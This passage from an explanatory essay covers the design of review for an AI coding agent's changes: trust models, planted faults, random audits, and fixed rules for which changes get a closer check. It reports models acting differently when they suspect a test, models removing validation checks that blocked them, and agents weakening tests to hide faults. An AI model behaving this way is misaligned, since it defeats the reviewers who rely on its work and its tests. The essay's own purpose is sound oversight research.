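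Suppose the system requires a closer check whenever predicted trust falls below 0.95. If the reviewer notices every fault, the first such check comes about 167 changes after the update, 17 of them faulty. If the reviewer notices half the faults, it comes after about 511 changes, 51 of them faulty. Requiring a check when predicted trust is high instead doesn't help much. Predicted trust reaches 0.95 after 15 good changes, so the system would then require a check on nearly everything, and it would stop requiring checks after the agent had been faulty for a while.

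A count of recent faults works better. The system could raise an alarm if Nadia has noticed at least three faults in the last 50 changes. If she notices every fault, the chance of an alarm is 89 per cent once 50 changes have passed since the update, and 1.4 per cent at any given time for an agent with a steady 1 per cent of faulty changes. The 500 good changes no longer affect the result, which solves the first problem, but if she misses half the faults, the chance of an alarm after the update is only 46 per cent.

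The count doesn't involve trust. The Beta model adds a forecast that Nadia will hardly become more careful after the update, so the design shouldn't depend on her doing so. That forecast is uncertain. Guo and Yang tested the model over 100 trials, not 600, and the two-kernel rule that Strickland, Farrell and colleagues preferred behaves quite differently. With the earlier example values for that rule, one noticed fault would cut her rating from 99.8 to about 65, and the next good change would return it to 97. Under either model, she would read most of the following changes with nearly full confidence.

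### Planting faults to find out what she misses

We can judge how faulty the agent's work is from the faults Nadia notices only if we know what share she catches. To measure that share, the system can occasionally give her a change with a known fault, record whether she catches it, and remove the fault before it can reach the program. Anthropic's experiment did this with commands.

If Nadia notices 5 real faults in 100 changes and catches 5 of 10 planted ones, the best estimate is that the agent made 5 / 0.5 = 10 faults. But catching 5 of 10 is consistent with a detection rate anywhere between 19 and 81 per cent, so the agent could have made between about 6 and 27 faults. If she caught 25 of 50, the range would narrow to between 8 and 14, before allowing for chance in how many real faults she noticed. With one planted fault in every 20 changes, Nadia would need to review 1,000 changes to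 see 50 planted faults. A team of ten would need to review 100 each, so the method suits a team better than one person.

The planted faults also have to resemble the agent's own. Catching a command that obviously wipes a disk shows that Nadia is paying attention, but not that she can spot a subtle error in tidy code, which 51 per cent of the developers surveyed found difficult. Planting faults can also change her trust in the agent and the way she reviews its work. If she blames the agent for five planted faults, her predicted trust after the 500 good changes falls from 0.998 to 0.979. Telling her at once that a fault was planted keeps her from blaming the agent, and knowing that more may come might make her read more carefully. That would be welcome, but the detection rate would then be that of engineers who expect planted faults.

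### Agents that change or behave differently when watched

A software update breaks the Beta model's assumption that the agent's ability is constant. Restarting a single tally at each update would confuse Nadia's trust with the agent's reliability, so a system needs a tally for each. The trust tally records what Nadia has noticed, and it should continue through an update because she still remembers the agent's 500 good changes. The reliability tally records what independent checks have found. It should restart with little confidence in either direction, because the old record describes a different agent.

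Both tallies also assume that work done under review is a fair sample of all work. That assumption is becoming harder to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. More capable models are also better at spotting signs that a situation is artificial, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual. Some of OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, with a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points across six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The gap seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was about. Attempts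 in which the model correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests matched real cases only approximately.

The practical danger for Nadia is that the agent might be able to tell which changes will be read closely, for instance from a project file that lists the folders needing a second reviewer. The system can choose changes for audit at random after the agent has finished them, so that nothing in the task distinguishes an audited change from any other. The agent may still behave differently because audits exist, but it can't reserve its best work for the changes that will be audited.

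### CRiDiT and the gap between two estimates

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares a person's trust in it with its own trustworthiness while the person uses it. It estimates trust mainly from whether the person accepts its answers, and partly from their ratings. It estimates trustworthiness from evidence about its answers, using a method for combining conflicting evidence. If estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a threshold, the system diagnoses overtrust and responds with a warning and sometimes a prompt to the language model. If the gap is in the other direction, it diagnoses undertrust.

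Fifteen people used the system for hiring, financial or legal tasks, with 144 steps logged in total. A hidden observer graded events for the machine's estimate and inserted faults, corrections and explanations. The study exposed problems in the design, as it was intended to.

The machine's estimate started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general benchmark. People's estimated trust started at 0.658 on average. All 15 sessions therefore began with a diagnosis of undertrust before anyone had asked a question.

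The thresholds failed as well. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, at 0.06 against 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, so that the system would be most sensitive there. But the gap crossed the threshold on 64 per cent of legal steps, compared with 82 per cent of financial steps and 69 per cent of hiring steps, because gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller. The two estimates have no common unit, so a threshold on the gap between them has no fixed meaning.

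If the agent's changes stay 90 per cent correct and Nadia notices every fault, her trust settles at 0.82 under the Beta model. Subtracting 0.90 gives a gap of −0.08, which is just beyond all three CRiDiT thresholds. The system would keep telling her indefinitely that she trusts the agent too little, even though the gap comes entirely from the double weight she gives to failures.

The system's response to a gap also matters. A standing warning to verify the output, on its own, left estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps with diagnosed overtrust. Corrections narrowed the gap on all 6 such steps, while explanations that added context did so on 1 of 4. Ding and colleagues conclude that corrections suit overtrust better. But the observer counted a correction as positive evidence, which by design raised the machine's estimate, so a correction can close the gap while leaving the person as trusting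 as before. Correcting Nadia's faulty code is worth doing, but it gives her no reason to read the next change more carefully.

### Guiding attention or dictating it

A designer with a good model might want to use it to choose which changes Nadia reads. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tried something similar in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, with people who supervised eight simulated robots in a search-and-rescue task. They used earlier data to compute which robot an operator should attend to at each moment, and the model predicted that following this schedule would raise the score by nearly three points.

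Twelve people then worked in three modes. They chose robots themselves, chose with the model's recommendations highlighted, or had the computer choose. Scores were lowest when the computer chose, but the differences between modes were not significant.

The predictions had gone wrong for two reasons. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15. And when the computer picked the robot, people needed 1.6 seconds longer to deal with it than in the first study, partly because they had to work out what was happening. The model had assumed that changing the schedule would not affect such times. Crandall and colleagues concluded that operators should be able to use a model's predictions as guidance rather than have to follow them, since small changes can make the predictions unreliable.

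Their data support the warning about dictating more strongly than they support guiding, which also brought no significant improvement. With 12 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of any mode. But a trust model fitted to engineers who review freely could fail for the same reason as theirs, because it may no longer describe the engineers once it controls what they review. A new keyboard shortcut for "approve" could also make it inaccurate, as the scroll wheel did. The model can reasonably highlight changes that deserve a closer look and give a reason that Nadia can judge, such as "three faults in this folder since the update", but she should be able to look elsewhere first.

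### Adaptive checks and fixed rules

Fixed rules set the minimum review that neither Nadia nor a model of her may skip. They select changes for review based on the change itself, the date or chance, regardless of how much she trusts the agent.

| Basis for a closer check | What it handles well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | High stakes, whatever the agent's record | Dangerous changes that the list leaves out |
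| Recent update | A sudden drop in quality | Updates that nobody announces |
| Random selection | Unannounced changes, and agents that react to review | Rare faults, which need many audits |
| Predicted trust | Differences between engineers | Long good records and unnoticed faults |

Suppose that, under the rule for updates, a second engineer closely checks the first 30 changes after every update and catches 80 per cent of faults. If 10 per cent of changes are faulty, the chance of catching at least one within those 30 is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or 92 per cent. The trust trigger needed about 167 changes, even with perfect detection.

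Random audits give a slower warning. If the second engineer audits one change in ten with the same care, she finds a fault about once in every 125 changes. But the audits still work when nobody knows that anything has changed, and they provide the independent evidence needed for the second tally.

Projects already sort changes by kind. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that projects that merge some agents' work without review do so for 69 per cent of changes to tests, 41 per cent of restructured code and 25 per cent of bug fixes. The figure for tests is worrying because reviewers use automated tests to judge other changes, so an agent that weakens a test can hide its later faults from everyone who relies on that test. OpenAI reports that it has found in audits that models removed validation checks that blocked their progress. A rule that treats changes to tests as low-risk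 would let such removals through, so Nadia's list should include changes to tests along with payment code, access rights and anything that deletes data.

Checks can also adapt to the agent's behaviour without estimating anyone's trust. Anthropic's automatic mode allows some actions by fixed rules and sends the rest to a classifier, which applies a set of block rules. The mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the experiment with the planted command, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. On that evidence, asking Nadia to approve every routine command wastes attention that she could give to pull requests. Those testers were not reviewing carefully, so the result doesn't support dropping careful review.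 The classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions, and Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

That leaves a modest role for the trust model. Fixed checks take as much of a careful engineer's time as a careless one's, and a model that could distinguish the two could be used to direct extra checks to where they would find the most problems. It should only be used to add checks, because its errors are largest when the agent has a long good record and nobody is noticing faults, which is when removing a check would do the most harm.

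An experiment could test whether even the extra checks are worth having. Every engineer would work under the same fixed rules. The trust model would determine when a random half of them got an extra, closer check, and the rest would get the same number of extra checks at random times. The company would plant faults in the work and compare how many each group let through. If the groups did equally well, the company could drop the trust model and keep the random checks, which are cheaper and don't require anyone to monitor Nadia's state of mind.
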